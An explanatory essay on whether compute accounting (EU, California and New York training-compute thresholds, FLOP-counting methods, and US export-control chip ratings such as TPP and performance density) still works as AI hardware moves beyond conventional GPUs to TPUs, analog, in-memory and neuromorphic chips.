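# Can compute accounting survive a shift away from conventional GPU designs?

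## What compute accounting is, and what it counts on a GPU

Compute accounting is the practice of measuring, reporting and verifying how much computing power, or "compute", is available for AI and how much is used. Companies do it to manage budgets and energy bills. Researchers do it because the compute used to build a model is a rough guide to what the model can do. Governments have taken it up because compute is easier to track and restrict than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the standard reasons: outsiders can detect large training runs because they need physical sites and a great deal of power; sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips; and arithmetic operations can be counted, which gives a proxy for capability.

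The existing schemes were developed around the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally built for drawing images. Other chips now compute quite differently. A change of chip can undermine a count in three ways that people often confuse: the count may have no definite value, it may no longer track anything useful, or it may be sound but impossible for outsiders to check.

### Three ledgers

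A *training count* is the total number of operations used to train one model. Regulators use it to decide which models carry extra duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

A *chip rating* is based on the top speed of a piece of hardware. US officials use one, called total processing performance, to decide which chips fall under export controls. Researchers also multiply top speeds by unit sales to estimate how much capacity a company or country has.

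A *usage record* tracks how machines are used over time. Cloud companies already keep a good one because they bill from it. Ansari lists its contents as chip-hours, the types of chip a customer used, the network layout and the power draw. Some proposals would also have a counter inside each chip log its operations. The record is partly a check on what developers declare. If a company reports one modest training run but its machines ran at full capacity for six months, someone can ask what the machines were doing.

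A regulator who counted only the training of finished models would miss most of OpenAI's computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and about half to serve its products. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, had earlier estimated that most of the company's 2024 research compute went to experiments and not to the final training of any model.

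Compute accounting has few shared standards. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once compared it with financial accounting, where shared rules let outsiders compare companies, and noted that compute had no generally accepted rules of this kind. According to Ansari's April 2026 survey, the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical means of checking them.

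### Operations, bits and peaks

Most compute accounting counts FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores with an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Nearly all the arithmetic in AI models is matrix multiplication, and its basic step is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies an input by one of the model's parameters and adds the product to a running total. By convention, one MAC counts as two operations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million MACs per pass, or two million operations.

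Training runs examples through the model and slightly adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. Inference runs the finished model. Both consist mostly of MACs, so one unit can measure both.

How long an operation takes depends on how many bits each number has. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. One reason is that the circuits are smaller, so more of them fit on the chip. *Advanced Technologies*, a 2026 MIT lecture by Emer and Sze, shows figures from 2014 in which a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 1,640 square micrometres of silicon and a 32-bit one takes up 7,700. The other reason is that the same wires carry twice as many numbers per second. The multiplier shrinks by more than half but the wiring around it does not, which is roughly why speed doubles rather than quadruples. Common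 formats for AI have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

Makers also quote two top speeds. The dense peak assumes that the chip processes every number. The sparse peak assumes that a fixed share of the parameters are zeros, and makers include the operations on those zeros even though the chip skips them. Nvidia rates its 2022 flagship, the H100, at just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second dense and just under 4,000 trillion sparse. Confusing the two figures therefore causes an error of a factor of two.

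No real job reaches the peak. Utilisation is the share of it that a job does achieve, and the rest of the time goes mostly on waiting, for data from memory or for results from other chips. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, and that is a well-tuned run. Utilisation is what ties the three ledgers together:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

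An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them do about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and reach 10²⁵ after 29 days. A regulator who knows the chips and the running time can therefore check a declared training count, to within the uncertainty in utilisation. If the developer switches to 8-bit numbers and everything else stays the same, the chips do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in those 29 days, but a bare count of FLOP doesn't show that each operation is less precise.

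### What the counts lean on in a GPU

The calculation above works because of some quite specific facts about GPUs.

- The arithmetic is digital and runs to a clock. Each MAC unit completes a known amount of work per tick, so the top speed is a simple product: 250,000 units, times two operations, times two billion ticks per second, is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Digital arithmetic also repeats exactly, as long as the chip does the steps in the same order.
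- The maker publishes the peak speed. A regulator can rate the chip from its datasheet without testing one.
- The main memory is separate. It sits beside the processor as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that feed it data quickly. This gives regulators a second number to rate, the speed of the link, and gives monitors some traffic to measure. The link matters because moving data is expensive: in the figures that Emer and Sze show, reading a 32-bit number from ordinary DRAM outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, and multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7.
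- The chip is programmable. The same GPU can train a model, serve it to customers or simulate the weather, so one rating covers every job, and an inspector can rerun a declared job on another chip of the same model. The price of this is that the rating alone leaves open which job the owner ran.
- A frontier model needs thousands of GPUs at once, on a fast network. That means large buildings, large power bills and a lot of traffic between chips. Executive Order 14110, a US order that President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025, leaned on this directly: it set reporting duties for clusters above a certain total speed whose network also ran faster than 100 gigabits per second.

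### TPUs and Trainium: a mild departure

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are not GPUs. Both companies designed their chips for neural networks from the start and devoted much of the silicon to large grids of multiply-accumulate (MAC) units, called systolic arrays. Numbers pass between neighbouring units on each clock cycle, so a value read from memory once can be used in many multiplications.

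This changes very little for compute accounting, because everything on the list above is still present. The grid runs on a clock and does digital arithmetic, so multiplying the number of units by the clock rate still gives peak throughput. HBM supplies its data. Developers program the chips and connect thousands of them over a fast network.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chips to "H100-equivalents" by simply dividing each chip's dense peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's. The seventh-generation TPU scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Another number format, or the export-control rating, would give the same ratios in most cases, because peak speed on all these chips usually doubles when the bit width halves.

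However, the common scale is based on chips' nominal specifications. In a separate note on chip ownership, Epoch AI warns that an H100-equivalent from one maker may be more or less useful than one from another, depending on memory, bandwidth and the state of the software. The conversion works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and is already becoming less accurate for inference. Epoch AI reported in a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. This happened on conventional chips, so a compute count can lose some of its meaning even without a change in hardware design.

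Two other things do change with the chip's maker, though neither affects the count itself. First, Google runs many of its TPUs in its own data centres, so that work involves no sale to an outside developer, and the company under inspection holds the billing records. Second, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and that different chips add in different orders. An inspector who reruns the work on GPUs therefore cannot expect to reproduce a TPU's output digit for digit.

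### Four larger departures

A wafer-scale chip is a single processor made from almost a whole silicon wafer, whereas an ordinary chip is a small piece of one. The wafer-scale chip keeps its working data in SRAM, a fast memory spread among the processor's arithmetic units.

Processing in memory does the arithmetic inside or beside the memory that holds the data. The parameters then stay in place, which eliminates much of the traffic between memory and processor.

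An analog accelerator computes with physical quantities such as current, charge or light instead of digital numbers. In the simplest electrical version, which Emer and Sze draw, the input is a voltage and the parameter is the conductance of a resistor. The current through the resistor is the product of the two, and the currents on a shared wire add up by themselves.

A neuromorphic chip consists of artificial neurons that send one another short signals called spikes. It computes mainly when a spike arrives, so the amount of computation depends on the data as well as the size of the model.

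These classes overlap. According to Emer and Sze, designers typically need analog methods to compute inside a memory array. They also count HBM as a way of bringing memory nearer to the processor, so ordinary GPUs already do this to a small degree.

### How far the shift has gone

According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips made up about half of that total and supplied over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of that year in H100-equivalents. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

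| Maker | Kind of chip | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | GPU | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | GPU | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Ascend, a matrix processor | 132,000 | 2.9% |

So nearly 30% of the new capacity already came from chips other than GPUs, and all of it can be measured on the common scale.

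Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power, because the newer chips are faster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and Oracle plans to rent them out. Anthropic's stock-market filing ties roughly $400 billion of its commitments to TPUs. OpenAI also has its own chip, which Broadcom had begun to ship by September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

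It is less clear that the TPU is gaining on Nvidia. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. TPU shipments also roughly doubled in the nine months from the last quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. If the general trend held over that period, Google's share barely changed.

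Growth that fast means the mix of chips can change quickly. Epoch AI observes that chips shipped in the last two years would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. A new class of chip that took most sales for two years would therefore dominate the world's stock.

It is harder to establish which chips were used to train which frontier models. Ríos and colleagues audited the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of 3,876. They found no sign of any chip for at least 40 percent. Google trains on its own TPUs, and Amazon used both Trainium and Nvidia chips for its Nova Pro. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia hardware and reportedly used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4. Public reports link both Anthropic and OpenAI to Nvidia, TPU and Trainium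 chips, but neither company discloses which hardware trained which model. So for some of the most capable models, public information doesn't show what kind of chip a count of training compute would refer to.

The table omits wafer-scale, in-memory, analog and neuromorphic chips, mostly because their market share is small and partly because people have not always looked for them. Epoch AI says the five makers it follows account for the large majority of capacity. The audit by Ríos and colleagues has no category for the wafer-scale chip maker Cerebras, although Cerebras trained a family of language models on its own hardware. Epoch AI may add makers as they scale up production, so a new class of chip could grow for some time before it appears in the figures people use to watch for one.

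## Counting the operations used to train a model

The EU, California and New York all put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train, but they don't all count the same operations.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this definition, as the comparison on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page shows.

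California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act now uses the same number and wording (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Neither law defines an operation any further. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the threshold in New York's first version as 10²⁶ "computational operations" combined with compute costs of over $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

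The word "assignment" in the EU definition is odd. An assignment stores a value, so the definition, read literally, counts more operations for a chip that copies numbers back and forth than for one that leaves them in place. The Commission's formulas, described below, count only arithmetic.

Integers are a more serious problem. If a developer does the matrix multiplications of a training run with 8-bit integers, California and New York count every one. The EU text seems to leave most of them out, but the Commission could make two arguments for counting them, and a court could go either way. First, the run would probably still keep some quantities in floating point, and the word "involving" in the Act's definition is loose. Second, the Act describes floating-point numbers as integers of fixed precision scaled by an exponent, which also fairly describes a block of integers that share one scale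 factor.

Analog multiplication doesn't fit any of the existing wordings. A current through a resistor isn't an integer or a floating-point number until a converter at the edge of the array converts it. For the layer in the previous section, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a digital chip does two million operations per pass. An analog array would convert about 1,000 numbers on the way in and 1,000 on the way out, which would count as a few thousand integer operations at most under a literal reading of California's law.

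Spiking chips fit the American states' rules better, at least if they are digital, because adding an integer to a neuron's state when a spike arrives is an integer operation. The total then depends on how many spikes the data trigger.

New York's original phrase, "computational operations", could have covered all of these chips. But it would not have settled whether a wire that adds up 1,000 currents performs one operation or about 1,000. Lawyers might have taken the phrase to mean floating-point operations anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained it that way in brackets.

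The EU can change its compute threshold more easily than the unit it is measured in. Article 51, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, has the Commission amend the thresholds when necessary, for instance because of "increased hardware efficiency", and add benchmarks and indicators, but it doesn't mention the unit's definition in Article 3. Even the threshold has proved hard to change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the current one would cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. California has a better mechanism for this problem because its Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting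 by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

An undercount doesn't free a European developer completely, since the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

### Two ways to get the number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will interpret the AI Act when enforcing it. They let a developer use any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and they describe two such methods.

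The hardware method is the calculation from the previous section: number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

The model method starts from the network. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a token is a word or a piece of one), the approximation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, uses each parameter in one multiply-accumulate per token, which counts as two operations. The backward pass, which computes how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four.

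Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours at 38 to 43 percent utilisation. The H100's dense 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second.

- Model method: 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵
- Hardware method: 30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.38 (or 0.43) = 4.2 × 10²⁵ (or 4.7 × 10²⁵)

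The hardware method gives a figure 10 to 25 percent higher than the model method. Part of the gap arises because the model method leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues include this work in a fuller calculation and get 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations. The rest of the gap could be chip-hours used for restarts, checks or later fine-tuning. All of these figures put the model well above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

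Only the hardware formula contains a chip rating, so the model formula would still give 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations if Meta had trained the same network on TPUs, a wafer-scale chip or an analog machine with no meaningful peak speed. This independence from the chip is the most useful property either method has for compute accounting on unfamiliar hardware.

The hardware method is also less independent of the model method than it looks. Meta published "model FLOP utilisation", which engineers calculate by multiplying the number of tokens the machines process per second by the operations the model needs per token, then dividing by the peak speed. The hardware formula multiplies by the peak speed, which cancels that division. If Nvidia had rated the H100 at twice the speed, Meta would have reported half the utilisation and the total would be the same.

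An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the running time can't use this method. They have to assume a utilisation, and any error in the chip's rating carries over to the total. For language models on familiar chips, Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation of 20 to 60 percent, so estimates can differ by a factor of three even there. A new class of chip has no track record from which to estimate such a range.

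The model method requires knowing the number of parameters and tokens, which developers may guard more closely than their chip counts. It also requires a predictable number of operations per token. The formula works for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, if one counts just the active parameters. In a spiking network, the number of operations varies with the data, so no fixed coefficient can replace the 6 in the formula.

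### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models for which Epoch AI's database had both estimates. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were probably much further apart. Even the average difference exceeds the Commission's 30 percent margin of error, so two competent people could apply the two official methods to the same training run and each find the other's estimate outside that margin.

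One proposed remedy is to require developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product, as the official figure. If the estimates are 1 and 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.18, which differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. This limits how far the official figure can differ from whichever estimate is right. It does not correct errors that both estimates share, which are likely given how utilisation usually enters the hardware method.

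The study's main text specifies the geometric mean, but its annex, which is meant as model guidance for regulators, specifies the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is always a little lower when the estimates differ. If a model's estimates are 0.85 × 10²⁵ and 1.19 × 10²⁵, again a factor of 1.4 apart, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.992 × 10²⁵, just under it. Few models will be that close, but a legal threshold needs a single rule for those that are.

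The Commission did not adopt the proposal. Its guidelines let the developer choose one method, so a developer near the threshold could choose the one that gave the lower figure, as long as it documented its assumptions and honestly believed the result.

Requiring both figures would still be worthwhile, because a large gap between them is a reason to look more closely. If regulators want only one method, the study favours the hardware one because it is simple, covers any training technique and protects trade secrets. These are good reasons to use it on GPUs, but the hardware method is the more likely of the two to fail on a new chip without a trustworthy peak speed.

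### BitNet, and what counts as one operation

The model method avoids the chip rating, but people still have to decide what counts as an operation when the arithmetic changes. Erben and colleagues get this wrong in their BitNet example. BitNet is a language-model design whose parameters are always +1 or −1 during computation. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a sign, so most of the multiplications disappear and the additions remain.

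The paper's stated rule is sensible: calculate "actual operations performed rather than theoretical full-precision equivalents". The paper follows this rule elsewhere, for example by leaving out zero-valued parameters that the chip skips. For BitNet, however, it adjusts the operation count by energy use. It divides the energy of a 16-bit multiplication and addition (7.66 picojoules) by that of the BitNet equivalents (0.20 picojoules), which gives a ratio of 38.3. It then divides the usual coefficient of 6 by this ratio to get 0.16.

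That is a ratio of energies, and it can't turn one count of operations into another. An addition that uses a thirty-eighth of the energy is still one addition. (The footnote also describes the result as a formula for inference, although the 6 it starts from is the coefficient for training.)

Counting the operations gives a very different answer. For each parameter and token:

- The forward pass needs one addition where it used to need a multiplication and an addition.
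- The backward pass sends the errors back through the same parameters, which again takes one addition.
- The backward pass also works out how much to change each parameter. It does this by multiplying the layer's inputs by the errors, and neither of these is limited to +1 and −1, so this part still takes two operations.

The total is 4. An ordinary GPU would typically multiply by +1 and −1 as it does by any other number, so the total there stays at 6.

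The choice matters a great deal. For a BitNet with as many parameters and training tokens as Llama 3.1 405B:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Training count | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | operations on an ordinary GPU | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| 4 | operations on a chip that skips the sign multiplications | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| 0.16 | energy, relative to 16-bit arithmetic | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | no, by a factor of ten |

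The energy ratio also depends on how the chip is manufactured. The 0.16 was calculated for one generation of manufacturing (7-nanometre) and one size of model. The study reports savings from 8.8-fold to 38.8-fold, which would put the coefficient between 0.68 and 0.15. A regulator who used the coefficient would have to revise a model's count whenever its hardware improved.

Its annex also contradicts the example by recommending that all operations count equally, whatever their precision. The European Commission adopted that rule in its guidelines, so developers can't discount low-precision arithmetic. But the rule doesn't close the gap in the Act's definition. If the remaining additions use integers, a developer could still argue that they are not floating-point operations.

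FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, designs its AI processor around tensor contraction, which extends matrix multiplication to arrays with more than two dimensions. One FLOP on such a chip still does no more work than one on a GPU.

A contraction chip does the same number of operations as a GPU for the same calculation. Contracting two arrays means multiplying matching entries and adding the products along the dimensions the arrays share, so the number of multiply-accumulates is the product of the sizes of all the dimensions involved. For 32 pairs of 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or 32 billion multiply-accumulates. A GPU that handles the pairs as 32 separate matrix multiplications also does 32 billion. One instruction may well do more on a contraction chip, but none of these laws is based on the number of instructions.

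The design can reduce training time. If the chip rearranges less data and wastes fewer arithmetic units on awkwardly shaped arrays, its utilisation rises, and the hardware formula already accounts for utilisation.

The one real complication is that the number of operations can depend on the order in which a program multiplies three or more arrays. To multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and a list of 1,000 numbers, a program can combine the matrices first, which takes about a billion multiply-accumulates, or start with the list, which takes two million. Good software picks the order that needs fewer operations, and it can do so on GPUs as well as on other chips.

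### Training on more than one kind of chip

The hardware formula is easiest to apply when one set of identical chips does all the training. In much current training, the model first generates outputs, such as attempted solutions to mathematical problems, and then learns from them. Generating outputs is inference, so a developer can do it on chips built for inference and do the learning on other chips.

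Generating training data can take more operations than training on it. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and the training on that move took about 10¹¹, a ratio of more than 500. They include the search in the training count because the moves were valuable mainly to the version of the program that was learning from them.

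One proposal for language models would leave out the operations used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. The European Commission is stricter. If the data are not public, the developer must count every forward pass that produced them, including those for discarded outputs. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generation takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes 6. If the samples are equally long and the same model does both jobs, generation accounts for 200 of every 260 operations, so about 77 percent of the count can come from inference chips.

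The California and New York rules are less detailed. Both include computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs, so they presumably count the computing used to generate those outputs. Neither mentions synthetic data made before training. The same project could have a noticeably different total under EU rules than under California's.

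The Commission's method for mixed hardware is also unreliable. For developers with several types of chip, the guidelines recommend taking an average peak speed, weighted by the number of units of each type, and multiplying it by an average utilisation, but they don't explain how to weight the utilisation. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40 percent utilisation, and 10,000 inference chips with a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ at 5 percent, since inference often uses little of a chip's peak. The training chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and the inference chips 2 × 10¹⁸, for a total of 6 × 10¹⁸. With plain averages, the formula gives 20,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 22.5 percent, or about 11 × 10¹⁸, which is nearly double the correct total.

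A simple fix is to calculate the operations for each type of chip separately and add the results, which the guidelines don't forbid. This is harder when training and generation run on the same chip at the same time with different number formats. Erben and colleagues note that GPUs can't report utilisation separately for each process, and suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

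If the inference chips have no usable rating, the developer can still calculate their share of the operations from the model, as 2 × parameters × tokens generated. A mixed total like this is well defined even when some of the chips are analog, but it is harder to check. Discarded samples leave no trace in the finished model or its training data, so the only evidence of them is the developer's logs and the records of the machines that produced them.

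Counting is harder when the samples come from another company's model. The buyer knows how many tokens it paid for but usually not how many parameters the model used to produce them or what chips it ran on. The Commission's rule still appears to require the count to include those forward passes, so the buyer has to guess how many operations they took.

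## Rating chips for export controls

US export officials rate a chip before anyone has run a job on it, so they need a believable figure for its top speed, not a developer's logs or data on parameters, tokens or utilisation. A new kind of chip may not have such a figure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that need a licence for some destinations. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips. In October 2022, the first version of the entry covered only chips that did fast arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold versions of its GPUs in China with slower links but nearly the same arithmetic speed. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), officials learned that some uncontrolled chips were almost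 as good for training as the controlled ones. The present tests come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped link speed and rated chips on arithmetic alone.

### Total processing performance

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the datasheet. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more memory. It does 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,832.

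Several notes in the entry settle how to fill in the formula:

- The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies 4-bit parameters by 8-bit data, the bit length is 8. The width of the running total doesn't matter.
- If a chip handles several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts.
- Only dense speed counts. For the H200 this halves the figure that Nvidia advertises.
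- The exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip.
- The speed is the theoretical maximum, and BIS assumes that this is the highest value the maker claims in a manual or brochure.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps the rating nearly the same whichever number format is used. The H200 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same rating of 15,832.

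This works only as long as speed doubles when the bits halve. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU does about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits but about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, three times as many. Its 4-bit speed therefore gives it a TPP of about 60,000, while its 8-bit speed would give 40,000. Developers use 4-bit arithmetic mainly for inference, so the rating is still well defined but has become a worse guide to how fast the chip can train a model.

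### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would invite designers to cut a fast chip into several slow ones. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The two numbers combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a, the stricter part |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
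| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b, with easier terms in some cases |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Below 4,800, the entry leaves out chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as most graphics cards for games.

The density threshold of 5.92 makes sense as a geometric limit. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has that density if its logic covers 811 square millimetres, which is almost exactly the size of the H200's processor and close to the largest piece of silicon that standard equipment can print in one go. If a designer cuts such a chip into thirds, each piece has a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so it is still controlled.

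Nvidia responded with the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market that does 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so the chip fell outside every row of the table. Its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed often limits inference, so the H20 was much better for serving models than you would expect from its rating. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 anyway, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. The rating was designed for GPUs, but even for this GPU it no longer tracked what officials cared about.

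### What the wording assumes

Entry 3A090 covers more than conventional GPUs. Its notes name tensor processing units, "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the chips it covers, but the definitions are a problem.

The entry covers circuits with one or more "digital processing units". An analog accelerator nearly always has some digital circuitry to control the array and handle the simpler steps, so a lawyer could read the text in two ways. On one reading, a single digital unit brings the whole chip under the entry, and the exporter adds up all the processing units, including analog ones. On the other, only the digital units count. Suppose an analog array does 400 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit inputs and the digital part of the chip does 10 trillion. On the first reading, the array alone adds 2 × 400 × 8 = 6,400 to the chip's score, which puts it over the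 limit. On the second, the chip scores 160.

The formula then needs a bit length, which a voltage doesn't have. The obvious substitute is the bit length of the converter that sets the voltage, so an input from an 8-bit converter would count as 8-bit. But electrical noise may leave the product accurate to only 4 or 5 bits, in which case the rating overstates the chip's precision. A neuromorphic chip has a related problem with its maximum speed. If the chip only adds a number when a spike arrives, an official could treat the spike as a 1-bit input and the addition as a multiply-accumulate. The theoretical maximum is then the speed at which every connection carries a spike at every opportunity, and no useful program would come near it.

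The area used to calculate performance density includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon as fins or sheets instead of lying flat. Foundries moved to these about a decade ago, at roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Excluding older silicon makes sense for GPUs, because a designer could otherwise lower the density by adding cheap, older logic to the package. But makers of in-memory and analog chips often use older, planar processes, so the calculation leaves out that logic's area.

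For a chip with only planar logic, the density is TPP divided by zero. One reading is that an undefined density can't be "5.92 or more", so the chip is controlled only if its TPP reaches 4,800. Another is that dividing by a vanishing area gives a density above every limit. The first reading seems more natural, but it leads to strange results. Under it, a planar chip with a TPP of 2,000 escapes the entry. If the maker adds a modern controller of 20 square millimetres, the density becomes 100 and the stricter part of the entry applies, although the chip computes no faster.

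Officials who rate chips for export controls rely on the makers' published specifications. An engineer can check a GPU's claimed speed against its unit count and clock rate, but an unfamiliar design may not allow such a calculation, leaving officials with only the maker's claim.

### What a foundry can check

Even for digital chips, BIS has had trouble verifying declared ratings. Most AI chip designers have no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and often have a separate company package the finished silicon. The foundry has to decide whether the chip needs a licence.

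The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its 2025 rule why foundries often fail to identify chips that exceed the performance limits. A customer who wants to evade the controls can lie about a chip's performance. The customer's contract may forbid the foundry from examining the design files, and performance is hard to judge from them anyway. A customer can also order chips that fall below the limits and have another company combine several into a package that exceeds them. BIS had earlier told foundries to treat any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and look into it, but it found that smaller chips could reach the performance limits too.

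BIS therefore turned the burden round. It presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. "Advanced" here means the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, or non-planar transistors. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer has government approval or meets criteria that make it an "authorized" designer. BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and the wafer-scale chip maker Cerebras.
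- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

If the package contains no HBM, the allowance rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

One advantage of transistor count is that a foundry can estimate it without relying on anyone else's claims, because it knows which process it used and the area of the silicon. BIS gave this as its reason for choosing transistor count, preferring "verifiable technical metrics" to declared performance.

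The drawback is that transistor count is less closely tied to what a chip can do. The A100, Nvidia's flagship of 2020, has 54 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,992, or about 92 per billion transistors. The H200 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 198 per billion. A chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of 2,800 at the A100's ratio and 5,900 at the H200's. A limit of 30 billion transistors would therefore correspond to a TPP well below 4,800 for one design and well above it for the other, even though both are Nvidia GPUs.

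For other designs, the relation can fail entirely. Standard SRAM takes six transistors per bit, so 500 megabytes of it use 24 billion transistors, not counting any arithmetic units. In an analog array, a simple resistor can do a multiplication with few transistors or none. An analog chip made on an old planar process doesn't trigger the presumption anyway.

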